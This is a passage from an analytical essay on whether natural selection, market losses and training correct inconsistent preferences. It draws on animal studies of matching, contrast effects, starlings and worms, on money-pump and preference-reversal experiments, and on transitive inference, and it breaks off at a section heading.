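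When the string was short enough for the network to learn, the animats predicted almost every digit. On the shuffled sequence, they still answered 1 about two-thirds of the time, but their answers no longer lined up with the digits. When the string was too long to learn, selection favoured animats that answered 1 every time.

| What the animats evolved to do | Accuracy on the repeating string | Accuracy on shuffled digits |
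|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the string | Close to 100% | About 56% |
| Always answer 1 | About 67% | About 67% |

Greater capacity made the result on shuffled digits worse because it let selection find a rule that relied more on the order of the digits. Networks with eight hidden nodes could learn strings that networks with four could not. The smaller networks were limited to always answering 1, which is the best possible rule for digits in random order. Neither group had encountered shuffled sequences, so selection could not have favoured good performance on them, and the animats that always answered 1 did well there by luck.

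Looking for patterns can still be the better rule overall. In this task it adds 1/3 to accuracy when there is a pattern to learn, and subtracts only 1/9 when there isn't. If an animal can't tell the two situations apart, and a fraction *f* of the sequences it meets have a pattern, looking for patterns gives higher accuracy on average when *f*/3 is greater than (1 − *f*)/9, that is, when *f* is above a quarter.

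Feher da Silva and Baldo acknowledge that their simulation simplifies human behaviour, since each group of animats learned to reproduce one string, whereas people can look for many kinds of pattern. They also acknowledge that a network might be able both to learn short strings and to recognise random sequences, but they doubt that it would evolve to do so in a world where every sequence had a pattern it could learn. This leaves open what would evolve in a world where only some sequences had such a pattern, which is probably closer to the one humans evolved in.

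The simulation clearly shows that selection can leave behaviour in new situations uncorrected, but the uncorrected behaviour is more a suboptimal rule than a contradiction. A person who says "left, left, right" may believe that the light follows a pattern and that right is due next. This belief is false, but it fits the person's choices, so this is a failure of correspondence. Probability matching would be incoherent in someone who firmly believed that every flash had a two-thirds chance of being on the left and wanted only to guess correctly as often as possible, but still said "right" a third of the time.

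### Rules that part company in a new environment

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that several rules may all do well where they evolved yet differ in a new environment, such as a laboratory, where some may do very badly. Their example is the matching law, which is different from probability matching. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025) defines matching as behaviour in which the share of an animal's choices that go to each option equals the share of its rewards that come from that option. Every option the animal uses then gives the same average reward per visit. Researchers first saw this behaviour in pigeons, and later in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans.

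An invented example shows how the matching law could evolve and then fail. Suppose a bird makes 25 visits a day to two patches whose food runs down as it feeds. From *n* visits, it gets 4√*n* units of food at the first patch or 3√*n* at the second. A bird that follows the matching law makes 16 visits to the first patch and 9 to the second. It gets 16 units from the first and 9 from the second, an average of 1 unit per visit at each. Its total of 25 units is the most it could get from 25 visits, so selection wouldn't favour a bird that maximises its food over this one.

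An experimenter now replaces the second patch with a feeder that gives 1 unit on every visit and never runs down. The matching bird still makes 16 visits to the remaining patch and 9 to the feeder, because both still average 1 unit per visit, and it still gets 25 units. A maximising bird would get 29 units, 8 from 4 visits to the patch and 21 from 21 visits to the feeder. Matching therefore yields 4 units a day less than maximising in the laboratory, although the two rules did equally well in the conditions the bird evolved in.

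Animals may also do badly in laboratories because experimenters have removed a connection between past and future that existed in the wild. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reviews this idea. One example is the contrast effect, in which an animal's response to present conditions depends on whether past ones were better or worse. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a source that now delivers 20% than bees that have had 20% all along. Where conditions fluctuate unpredictably, past experience gives an animal some information about how they are likely to change next, so this response can make sense even though it looks irrational if only the present solution matters.

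Another example is state-dependent valuation. Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about when hungry to one they learned about when better fed, even if the two are equally profitable or, in some experiments, the other is more profitable. Evolutionary simulations suggest that this preference can evolve when the environment changes slowly between rich and poor periods, different foods are best in each, and animals can't directly perceive which period they are in. In such an environment, low energy reserves are a sign of a poor period, when choosing correctly matters most for survival, so selection favours animals that learn more strongly from food they get when their reserves are low.

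Fawcett and colleagues propose these explanations as hypotheses to test, and caution that showing how a bias could have evolved doesn't rule out other explanations. They predict that many biases will be stronger in species that depend on patchy, short-lived foods such as fruit and nectar than in grazing animals. The evidence so far is mixed. Studies have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The difference could reflect how the species live, or merely the nervous systems they inherited.

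If the explanations are right, the contrast effect is a false expectation about how conditions will change, because past conditions don't predict future ones in a standard laboratory test. State-dependent valuation looks more like a real inconsistency because the animal assigns different values to two foods that are equally good for it.

### A cycle of preferences that maximises food

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that the choices that bring in the most food can form a cycle when a food source may soon disappear or a better one may reappear. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result assumes that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

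Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with numbers. A forager meets some combination of three foods:

- A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time to handle.
- B provides 8 units of energy and takes 5 units of time.
- C provides 18 units of energy and takes 10 units of time.

A and C disappear after one unit of time, whether or not the forager takes them. B stays available if it is there at the start, and otherwise never appears. The best choice leads to the most energy over the next 20 units of time.

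When the forager meets A and B, taking A yields 20 units, but taking B four times yields 32. When it meets B and C, it can take C and then B twice, for 18 + 8 + 8 = 34 units, more than the 32 from B alone. When it meets A and C, there will be nothing left to eat after C, so C yields only 18 units, less than A's 20. The forager should therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C. If all three foods are present, it should start with C, so the presence of B also reverses its choice between A and C.

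A forager with a fixed ranking would get less food than one with cyclic preferences. For instance, if it ranked C above B and B above A, it would lose 2 units whenever it met A and C without B. Here selection would favour the cyclic preferences and remove the fixed ranking.

Huneman and Martens reply that the forager isn't irrational, because its preferences are between outcomes, and A, B and C are only ways of reaching them. There are four outcomes: C followed by two Bs (34 units), four Bs (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). A single ranking of these, from most energy to least, explains every choice. They compare this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone would accept an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. The person learns something about the acquaintance from the second offer,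 so having tea there is no longer the same outcome.

This reply is better grounded than the excuse that the cyclic trader enjoys the tour. Huneman and Martens measure outcomes by the energy the forager collects, which is what selection acts on in the model. Their description also implies that a forager that tracks how long foods last should stop showing the cycle if B disappeared after one helping, because the outcomes would then be worth 20 for A, 18 for C and 8 for B. Supposing that the trader enjoys the tour gives no such prediction. The reply therefore seems to succeed for a forager in the environment that the model describes.

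It is less convincing once the forager has left that environment. Fawcett and colleagues note that in laboratory tests of this kind, the options on offer don't predict which ones will be available later, but animals may respond as though they do. Suppose an experimenter offers pairs of the three foods and removes everything else after each choice. A forager that keeps its old rule still takes B over A, so it now gets 12 fewer units of energy, and its choices among the amounts of energy it actually receives form a cycle. If it wrongly expects B to remain available, it has a false belief, which experience should correct. If the cycle persists after long experience of the new arrangement, it becomes much harder to distinguish from real incoherence. A rule that produces an adaptive reversal in one environment can therefore produce a harmful inconsistency in another, because the rule was never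 under selection there.

### Risks that a whole population shares

Redescribing the options doesn't resolve every case. Jonathan Birch, reviewing Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), reports that Okasha finds most supposed examples of evolved irrationality unconvincing, for reasons like those of Huneman and Martens, but makes an exception concerning risk.

Suppose one type of animal has either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and another has either 1 or 8. Any individual that wants more offspring should prefer the first lottery. But suppose the first type's outcome depends on the weather, so all its members have 9 offspring in good years and 1 in bad years, while each animal of the second type has its own independent luck. The second type then averages 4.5 offspring every year. Over one good year and one bad one, the first type multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9 and the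 second by 4.5 × 4.5, which is about 20. The second type takes over, although its members choose the lottery with the lower average.

No utility function that rises with an animal's own number of offspring can explain this choice. Some biologists have proposed measuring an animal's success relative to the rest of the population, which would restore the link with expected utility. Huneman and Martens, following Okasha, object that an animal would then have to adjust its choices to how common each type was in the whole population, which is very unlikely. Birch prefers to describe the case as a conflict of interest between a gene, which does better by spreading its risks, and the individuals that carry it.

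Okasha also shows that selection of this kind can produce the reversal in choices between lottery tickets that violates the independence axiom. Evolution could therefore explain why people show the same reversal, but only if they respond to some sign of whether a risk is shared. Birch says experiments would have to show how often animals can influence the kind of risk they face, and how they choose when they can.

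Shared risk may also explain probability matching. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) describes a model in which nests in a valley succeed on sunny days and fail on rainy ones, nests on a plateau do the reverse, and the chance of sun is 75%. Nesting in the valley gives each individual's offspring the best chance of surviving, but if every member of a type nests there, the first rain wipes the type out. The fastest-growing type chooses the valley 75% of the time. Selection can therefore directly favour the same behaviour that, in the animats tested on shuffled digits, was a harmful side effect of learning patterns.

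### Choices that starlings seldom face

Starlings provide perhaps the best animal evidence for leftover inconsistency. A starling searching for grubs usually finds signs of one grub at a time and must decide whether to dig or keep searching. The right decision depends on what else is nearby, because digging for a poor grub takes time the bird could spend finding a better one. When a starling sees two grubs at once, it should usually take the better one.

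Freidin and Kacelnik (2011), in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, trained eight birds to peck at symbols that produced two food pellets after a delay. The delays were 3 and 8 seconds in one context, and 13 and 35 seconds in the other. Finding each symbol took about 2 seconds. If the two symbols in a context are equally common, a bird that accepts both in the first context waits an average of 7.5 seconds per pair of pellets, including search time, while one that rejects the 8-second symbol waits 7. In the second context, a bird that accepts both waits 26 seconds, and one that rejects the 35-second symbol waits 17. To get food as quickly as possible, the bird should therefore reject an 8-second delay in the first context but accept a 13-second delay in the second.

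The birds came closer to this ideal when a coloured light showed them which context they were in. But the light made their choices worse when the 8-second and 13-second symbols appeared together. The birds preferred the 8-second symbol without the light but had no reliable preference with it, although the timing of their pecks showed that they knew which food would come sooner. Freidin and Kacelnik argue that a tendency to judge food by its context is useful on balance, because starlings rarely face two items at once in nature. They also acknowledge that nobody has been able to measure, for any species, how much decisions about single items and choices between two items matter in the wild.

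The effect is easier to see when the delays are equal. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013), two symbols each led to food after 10 seconds. The birds had learned one alongside a 20-second symbol and the other alongside a 5-second symbol. When the two 10-second symbols appeared together, 69.7% of the birds' choices were for the one that had been the better of its pair. The paper suggests that starlings may face such choices too rarely in nature for selection to produce learning without this bias, which is the argument for leftover inconsistency applied to starlings.

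Whether these birds are inconsistent depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes consist only of food and waiting time, the two 10-second symbols lead to the same outcome, so no utility function can rank one above the other. But the birds' choices fit a stable ranking of the symbols themselves. They usually chose the 5-second symbol over the favoured 10-second one, and the favoured one over the other 10-second symbol.

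Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by supposing that each symbol prompts a response after its own typical interval, as it would if it appeared alone, and that the bird pecks at whichever symbol prompts the faster response. Simulations based on this idea predicted that the birds would choose the favoured 10-second symbol over the other 70.3% of the time, almost exactly what they did. The simulations were less accurate when the choice was between the favoured symbol and the 5-second one. They predicted that the birds would take the slower food 37.9% of the time, but the birds took it only 19.8% of the time.

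A bird that works this way has something like a single score for each item, which makes cycles unlikely even among items it has never seen together. But the context in which the bird learned each score also biases it. Selection for good decisions about one item at a time could therefore have made starlings unlikely to show cycles in choices they seldom face, while leaving them inconsistent in how they value items learned in different contexts.

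### Consistent and inconsistent worms

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, makes both consistent and inconsistent choices. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), worms chose among three places. When two contained different odours and the third a neutral solution, about twice as many worms went to the first odour as to the second. When a third odour replaced the neutral solution, this ratio reversed, although only about 10% of the worms chose the third odour. The study traces such effects to the way odours interact within single sensory neurons.

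Such a direct mechanical cause makes the reversal look more like a by-product of the worm's wiring than a clever foraging rule. But that doesn't prove it was harmless. The worms may often have met such mixtures of odours where they evolved, and either been slightly harmed by the reversal or gained from it in some way.

The same species makes consistent choices between foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) used a test of the kind Afriat's theorem supports, varying the density of two foods as an economist would vary their prices. The worms chose as if they were maximising a utility function. It is unclear what that function represents, since their choices did not maximise the amount of food, high-quality food or a simple measure of potential growth.

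*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies' choices among genetically distinct lines of females formed a transitive ranking, and that these choices helped the males produce more offspring.

These results fit the idea that animals are most consistent where consistency affects survival and reproduction. They are weak evidence for it, because the experiments used different kinds of choice and did not measure how much inconsistency in each would have reduced survival or reproduction.

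### What would identify a leftover inconsistency

A convincing example would have to show choices conflicting more often than they would by chance. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), a monkey called Ada made several cyclic choices among foods when she was full. But she faced each pair only twice, and an animal indifferent among three foods that picks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so Ada may not have cared much which food she got.

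The animal's condition also has to stay the same from one choice to the next. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that some supposed violations come from differences in hunger that the experiment created. Adding a third food source may change how much the animals have eaten by the time they choose, and a hungry animal can reasonably want something different from a well-fed one.

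Experimenters could also try to rule out an adaptive reversal by varying how long options remain available and checking whether the conflict changes. If an animal reverses its choices because it expects some foods to last, enough experience of foods that don't last should weaken the reversal.

The hardest claim to establish is that the conflict was harmless in ancestral conditions. If we assume this whenever we find an inconsistency, the thesis could explain any inconsistency, so it would predict nothing. Huneman and Martens make a similar complaint about explanations that treat irrational choices as a by-product of doing well in more common situations. Nobody can easily list the situations a species faced or say how frequent each was, so a theorist can choose whatever frequencies make the explanation work.

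Experimental evolution could avoid this problem. Fawcett and colleagues suggest using fruit flies, roundworms or other organisms with short generations to test evolutionary explanations of bias. To test the thesis, researchers could breed some populations in conditions that penalise a particular inconsistency and others in conditions that don't. If the thesis is right, the inconsistency should decline only in the populations where it does harm. If it declined in both, corrections to other choices would have to be carrying over to this one.

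### Human candidates

Some human inconsistencies are poor candidates because they have sensible explanations. Huneman and Martens mention shoppers who prefer a $150 television to a $200 one, but choose the $200 one when a $500 model is also on sale. The shoppers may have learned something from the $500 model about what a good television costs. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) argues that such reversals can be the best response to the available options. This explanation, unlike the result about vanishing food, applies even when the options will not disappear.

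Framing effects are better candidates. In a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the problem stated that 400 would certainly die under the first programme, most preferred the gamble. The outcomes are identical, so no ranking of them fits both majorities. People in ancestral conditions would rarely have faced the same choice between exact numbers twice in different words, so the conflict plausibly seldom did harm. But a speaker's choice of words often conveys information, and a listener who responds to it may usually benefit.

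The strongest candidates are probably preference reversals between choosing and pricing. Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $80, but values the first bet at $8 and the second at $12. These preferences form a cycle. If they will trade at those prices, a trader can sell them the second bet for $12, exchange it for the first, and buy the first back for $8, leaving them with no bet and $4 less. Neither hunger nor vanishing options would explain this, and the description of each bet stays the same throughout.

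*Choosing fast and simply* (2020) notes that researchers use such differences between methods of measuring preferences to argue that people have no fixed preferences and construct them while choosing. If so, choosing and pricing may rely on partly separate processes, and selection could improve one without making it consistent with the other. Our ancestors chose between things constantly but never had to put a cash price on a gamble. They did exchange goods, however, and deciding how much of one thing to give for another is a kind of pricing. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the inconsistency used to be harmless. In modern markets it can cost people money, and experimental economists have tested whether people still reverse their preferences when traders exploit them.

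## Does being punished for inconsistency in one market make people consistent elsewhere?

In a transcript from the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, a college student has to choose between two bets and put a price on each.

- Bet A gives 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

On average the bets are worth almost the same, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times, but his last prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B.

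Sarah Lichtenstein then talked him through a money pump. She sold him A for 550, swapped it for B, which he preferred, and bought B back for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem quickly but couldn't decide how to fix it. Pricing A below 400 would have made his answers consistent, but he didn't think A was worth that little to him, and he still said he would be happier playing B.

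In the standard form of preference reversal, people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of the experiments, reports that 42.5% of responses in one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiments had this form and only 3.1% had the opposite one. Careless answers alone should not produce such a lopsided result. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were not trying hard enough because nothing was at stake. But 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices when participants received a flat fee, and 70% did when they played for real money.

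To find the source of the conflict, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also offered people a sum of cash between their two prices. In the 620 reversals that allowed the test, people's choices formed a cycle only 10% of the time. About two-thirds of the time, people took the cash over the risky bet, although they had just priced that bet above the cash. So most people's choices were consistent with one another but conflicted with their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds.

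### Losing real money

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, subjected participants to an actual money pump. By Braga's account, 83 people saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and named a fair price for each. They knew that they would have to accept any trade their answers implied. Anyone whose prices contradicted their choice went through a round of losing trades and then answered again, until the two matched. Participants then moved on to the next pair.

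On the first pair 29 people reversed, and it took them an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. This drop alone doesn't show that losing money had a lasting effect, because the other 54 people reversed at a similar rate on the second pair (11 people, or 20%, against 17% of those who had already lost money). The difference was clearer on the third pair, where one of the 40 people who had been through the pump at least once reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never been through it. Since those 43 had already proved less prone to reversals, the comparison probably understates the effect of losing money, though the numbers are small.

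An earlier experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues had a control group. People answered questions about six pairs of bets twice, and some went through a money pump in between. Average reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60 in the money-pump group and from 1.89 to 1.68 in the group that only repeated the task. The money-pump group had more reversals to begin with, so part of its larger fall may be chance.

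Braga's main reservation about Chu and Chu's experiment is that nobody played any of the bets, so it didn't matter how much anyone liked them. People may have learned only to make two answers match, which would be enough to escape the money pump, without forming a settled view of what a risky bet is worth.

### Choices with no trader

If people learn from losses only to watch out for a trader, their preference reversals should return when the trader is gone. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by pairing a market-like setting that punished reversals with a second setting that had no market. People also reversed less in the second setting, even when the choices there were hypothetical and the prizes were environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They stopped reversing mainly by lowering the price they put on the risky option.

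Lowering the price is the right correction if overpricing causes most reversals, but the student in the transcript refused to do it because the lower price felt false to him. In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren found that people who had learned about money pumps also put lower prices on unlikely prizes outside the reversal tasks. These people may have corrected a general pricing error, or they may have become warier of long shots than their own tastes warranted.

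The follow-up also included people who learned about money pumps from hypothetical examples and never lost anything. The effects were much the same, so real losses were not essential. Understanding how the pump works was apparently enough.

### Markets that don't punish the conflict

Few people meet a money pump outside a laboratory. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) points out that in ordinary life transparent pumps are mostly confidence tricks. People probably avoid these more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked what happens when people trade repeatedly in a market where nobody exploits their inconsistencies.

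They tested what they call the market discipline hypothesis, which holds that traders tend to correct errors that have cost them something. This is close to the thesis that selection repairs only what it penalises. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a buyer and the market price turns out to be £4. If she bid £5, she buys at a loss of £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If she bid £3.50, she also bid too much, but she doesn't get the bet and loses nothing. Someone who values the bet at £6 and bids only £4.50 still buys it for £4, so that error costs nothing either. The hypothesis predicts that errors will disappear from market prices, because prices depend on the traders whose bids are close to them, while other traders will keep making errors that have no consequences.

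In the experiment, 175 students bought and sold two bets in small groups. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and the middle bid or asking price in each group set the market price. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

One inconsistency behaved as the hypothesis predicts. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists often call the endowment effect. Over the six rounds, this gap shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero in market prices, though it remained in individual bids.

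Preference reversals did not decline.

| Prices used for the comparison | Standard reversals, round 1 | Standard reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

With selling prices, the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. The auctions never compared a person's price with that person's choice, so people lost no money when the two conflicted, and the conflict persisted. This fits the thesis well, but another possible reason is that nobody played the bets between rounds, so people who had overpriced the risky one had little chance to find out how rarely it paid off.

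An earlier auction experiment by James Cox and David Grether seemed to show that markets remove the standard reversal, but much of the change was that reversals became less one-sided. Over five rounds, the share of people who chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher fell from 75% to 28%, while the opposite reversal rose from 8% to 33% of those who chose the riskier bet. The second-lowest asking price set the market price, and people tended to move their own asking prices towards it. Asking prices for risky bets vary widely, so the second-lowest is often far below the rest, and people would lower their prices simply by following the market. Loomes and colleagues used the middle price to avoid this problem.

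Punishment isn't always necessary for consistency, either. Peter Bohm offered people a choice between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen. When the offer was hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. In a single real auction among 32 finance students, only 15% did, and a similar share made the opposite reversal. The students had no earlier round in which to lose money. Real stakes did not make Grether and Plott's subjects more consistent, so the students' familiarity with this kind of decision may explain the result.

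### Card traders and snacks

In a field experiment in a sports card market, the economist John List found that the people with the most trading experience had the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. Experience may have closed the gap, or people without much of a gap may be more likely to become traders. Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, quote a further objection from Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler that too many other things vary in a real market to attribute such differences convincingly to the endowment effect. Trading experience leaves some inconsistencies in place. In another of List's studies, professional card dealers still made "more is less" choices, in which people value a collection more highly when it contains less.

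List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, asked whether trading cards makes children more consistent in choices unrelated to cards. At a shopping mall, children and teenagers chose among combinations of juice and crisps from 11 different menus, and received their choice from one of them. As in the example of the shopper with apples and pears, the test counted conflicts between choices that no stable taste for juice and crisps could explain. Among those who traded cards, 66% were fully consistent, compared with 34% of the others.

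To test whether trading was the cause, List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to keep, sell or swap. Which children got the gift depended on the hour they visited. Seven months later, 104 of the original 277 participants came back and faced similar choices between sweets and chewing gum. Those who had received the gift and traded made 1.93 fewer errors than before on average, while those who had neither received it nor traded made 0.09 more. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08).

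This comparison leaves out ten children who did not behave as their group was meant to. Two received cards but never traded, and their errors rose by about five. Eight received no cards but started trading anyway, and their errors fell by about four. If every returning child stays in the group set by the hour of the visit, errors fall by an average of about 1.6 with the gift of cards and 1.0 without it, so most of the difference disappears. List and Millimet's own estimates that use the gift in this way are also indistinguishable from zero.

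The improvement was also concentrated among children who became regular traders. They made 3.58 fewer errors, while those who only disposed of their gift made 0.43 fewer. More trading may produce more consistency, but the children decided for themselves whether to keep trading. In the later published version, with more than 800 subjects, List and Millimet again conclude that markets encourage consistent preferences. The 2004 results make that plausible, but they are much weaker evidence of transfer than the gap between 66% and 34% suggests.

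### What inconsistency costs, and who collects

List and Millimet also set up markets in which all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices. After a few rounds, prices and the volume of trade were close to what standard theory predicts for rational buyers, but the sellers took most of the gains. When the buyers were experienced and consistent, the two sides shared the gains more evenly. The inconsistent buyers therefore did lose something, but inconsistency may not have been the cause. They were also inexperienced, and people can bargain poorly without having circular preferences.

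A loss of this kind can happen without a deliberate trap, but competitors may also set traps. *Agency and Coherence* points out that developers usually train machine-learning models alone, so the models face less pressure to be coherent than they would among rivals looking for weaknesses. Ehmke and Shogren claim, more cautiously, that in human markets rational people can make a population more rational by exploiting others' irrational choices, depending on how much of this trading goes on.

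How much exploitation occurs depends on whether it is profitable. Chu and Chu's subjects needed an average of 1.7 rounds to learn. At $4 a round, the profit from the earlier pair of bets priced at $12 and $8, an exploiter would make about $7 from the average person before that person learned. Suppose it costs 20 cents to find out whether someone has exploitable preferences. Searching is then profitable only if more than about 3% of people have them. Below that share, exploiters would stop searching and the remaining incoherent people would be safe. Competition could thus make an incoherence rare without eliminating it. An exploiter can keep taking money from an agent that never learns from its losses until it has none left, so exploiters would continue searching for such agents even if they were much rarer.

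Some incoherent agents survive in very competitive environments. One example is the company board described earlier, whose majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Democracies can form a similar cycle over time, if one government replaces Y with X, the next replaces X with Z and a third replaces Z with Y. The country pays for each change and ends up where it started. Democracies still hold their own against rivals willing to exploit their mistakes.

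One reason may be that an outsider can rarely control the sequence of offers. A foreign rival usually can't decide which government comes next, or collect a fee when the country changes course. An insider, such as the chair of a company's board, has more control. Suppose a majority of the directors prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A chair who wants X can hold the vote between Y and Z first, so that Y wins and then loses to X. A chair who wants Y can start with X against Z, so that Z wins and then loses to Y. The chair can therefore exploit the cycle at the expense of the other directors. But if the plans are about equally profitable, the company loses almost nothing, so competition between companies puts little pressure on the board to become consistent.

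### Learning from a loss without understanding it

In the money-pump experiments, people who lost money on some bets became more consistent about others, including hypothetical ones that nobody could exploit. This suggests that correcting one inconsistency can help correct others. But these people could work out why they had lost, and in the 2007 follow-up an explanation alone had similar effects. Natural selection and gradient descent don't work out why a choice failed, so their corrections spread only to choices that share the mechanism they changed.

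The way people repaired their preferences suggests that correcting a general problem may not always require understanding it. If a single mechanism sets the price of every unlikely prize, weakening that mechanism after a few losses will lower all those prices, including ones no trader has tested. Blind selection could make that adjustment as well as a person could. If each kind of bet has its own mechanism, the untested prices will stay too high until someone understands the general problem and looks for them.

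The auctions run by Loomes and colleagues show that even people who can reason may leave a conflict unresolved when nothing draws attention to it. But the auctions lasted only six rounds, while selection works over thousands of generations or millions of examples. Experiments on people also can't easily separate insight from a simple adjustment to a shared mechanism, because people are capable of both. A cleaner test would give learners only a score on some comparisons, without explanation, and then check their answers to the rest.

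## Can training on some comparisons produce consistency on the untrained ones?

Psychologists have long tested this with a task called transitive inference. A learner sees two items at a time from a hidden list, A to E, and earns a reward for choosing the one that comes earlier. Training covers only neighbours: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers new pairs, such as B and D. Choosing D would form a cycle with the trained choices of B over C and C over D, but training never penalised that choice.

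B and D are the most informative pair. A won every time it appeared in training and E lost every time, so a learner that only counts wins will choose correctly in any pair that includes A or E. Of the six untrained pairs, only B and D includes neither, and B and D each beat one neighbour and lost to the other.

### Two learners with the same rewards

Suppose a learner gives each item a score, starting at 0, and chooses whichever item scores higher. Training aims for a gap of 1 in each trained pair. When the gap falls short, the learner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same fraction of the shortfall, so the scores always add up to zero. The only such scores with a gap of 1 in all four pairs are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. B therefore scores 2 more than D, although training never compared them.

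The first two steps show where B's lead comes from. Suppose the fraction is a quarter and the learner corrects all four pairs at once. After one step, A has 0.25 and E has −0.25. The other three are at 0, because each gained as much from its win as it lost from its defeat. In the second step, A is already ahead of B, so that pair needs a correction of only 0.1875, while B and C still need 0.25. B therefore gains more from beating C than it loses to A, and rises to 0.0625. D falls to −0.0625 because it loses more to C than it gains from beating E. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* proposes a similar rule, also with a gap of 1, for how neurons could learn rank.

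Now suppose another learner keeps a separate entry for each of the ten pairs. Training corrects four entries. The other six keep their starting values, because no training situation uses them. If the starting values are random, the six entries have 64 equally likely patterns. Only one fits the order A, B, C, D, E, the only order that agrees with the trained pairs, so the chance of full consistency is 1 in 64. On average, 3.25 of the ten groups of three items will form a cycle. With seven items there are 15 untrained pairs, and the chance of full consistency falls to 1 in 32,768.

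Both learners received the same rewards on the same pairs, and both end up choosing perfectly in training. The penalties in training therefore don't determine whether the untrained choices will be consistent. In this example, that depends on how the learner represents the items.

### Animals usually pass

In the first animal study of transitive inference, squirrel monkeys learned the four neighbouring pairs of a five-item list and were then tested on all ten pairs. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* reports that they chose correctly about as often as four-year-old children. Researchers have since reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species.

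Bullock and Todd discuss a 1998 review by Delius and Siemann, which concluded that simple associative learning could account for the results, so animals need not reason about order. Delius and Siemann suggested that pigeons, rats and people choose transitively because selection favoured telling similar stimuli apart, not because transitive preferences were useful in themselves. If so, selection for telling stimuli apart also removed cyclic preferences that it had never penalised.

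Value transfer is one associative explanation. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes it as an item picking up some of the value of whatever appears beside it. B appeared beside A, which always earned a reward, while D appeared beside C, which earned one only in some pairs, so B ends up worth more than D. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* supports an associative account for bees that learned a list of odours.

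A plain tally of rewards can't fully explain this, though. If an animal gets many extra trials with the last two items on the list, D and E, the tally will put D far above B. The learner with scores would not make this mistake, because its scores stop changing once the gap reaches 1. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* describes an experiment with this kind of extra training, and purely associative accounts don't easily explain the macaques' choices.

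Animals don't always make transitive choices. *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference*, a preliminary study, reports that transitive inference disappears when rewards are uncertain, as they usually are outside a laboratory. Bullock and Todd also cite Shafir, who found intransitive choices in foraging honeybees that had not been trained on the artificial stimuli they were offered.

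A consistent order can still be wrong. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* reports that people who saw the same few comparisons formed stable, self-consistent rankings that differed from the true order. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) cites a case in which animals came to rank items even though the feedback on their choices was completely random.

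### Between a set of scores and a lookup table

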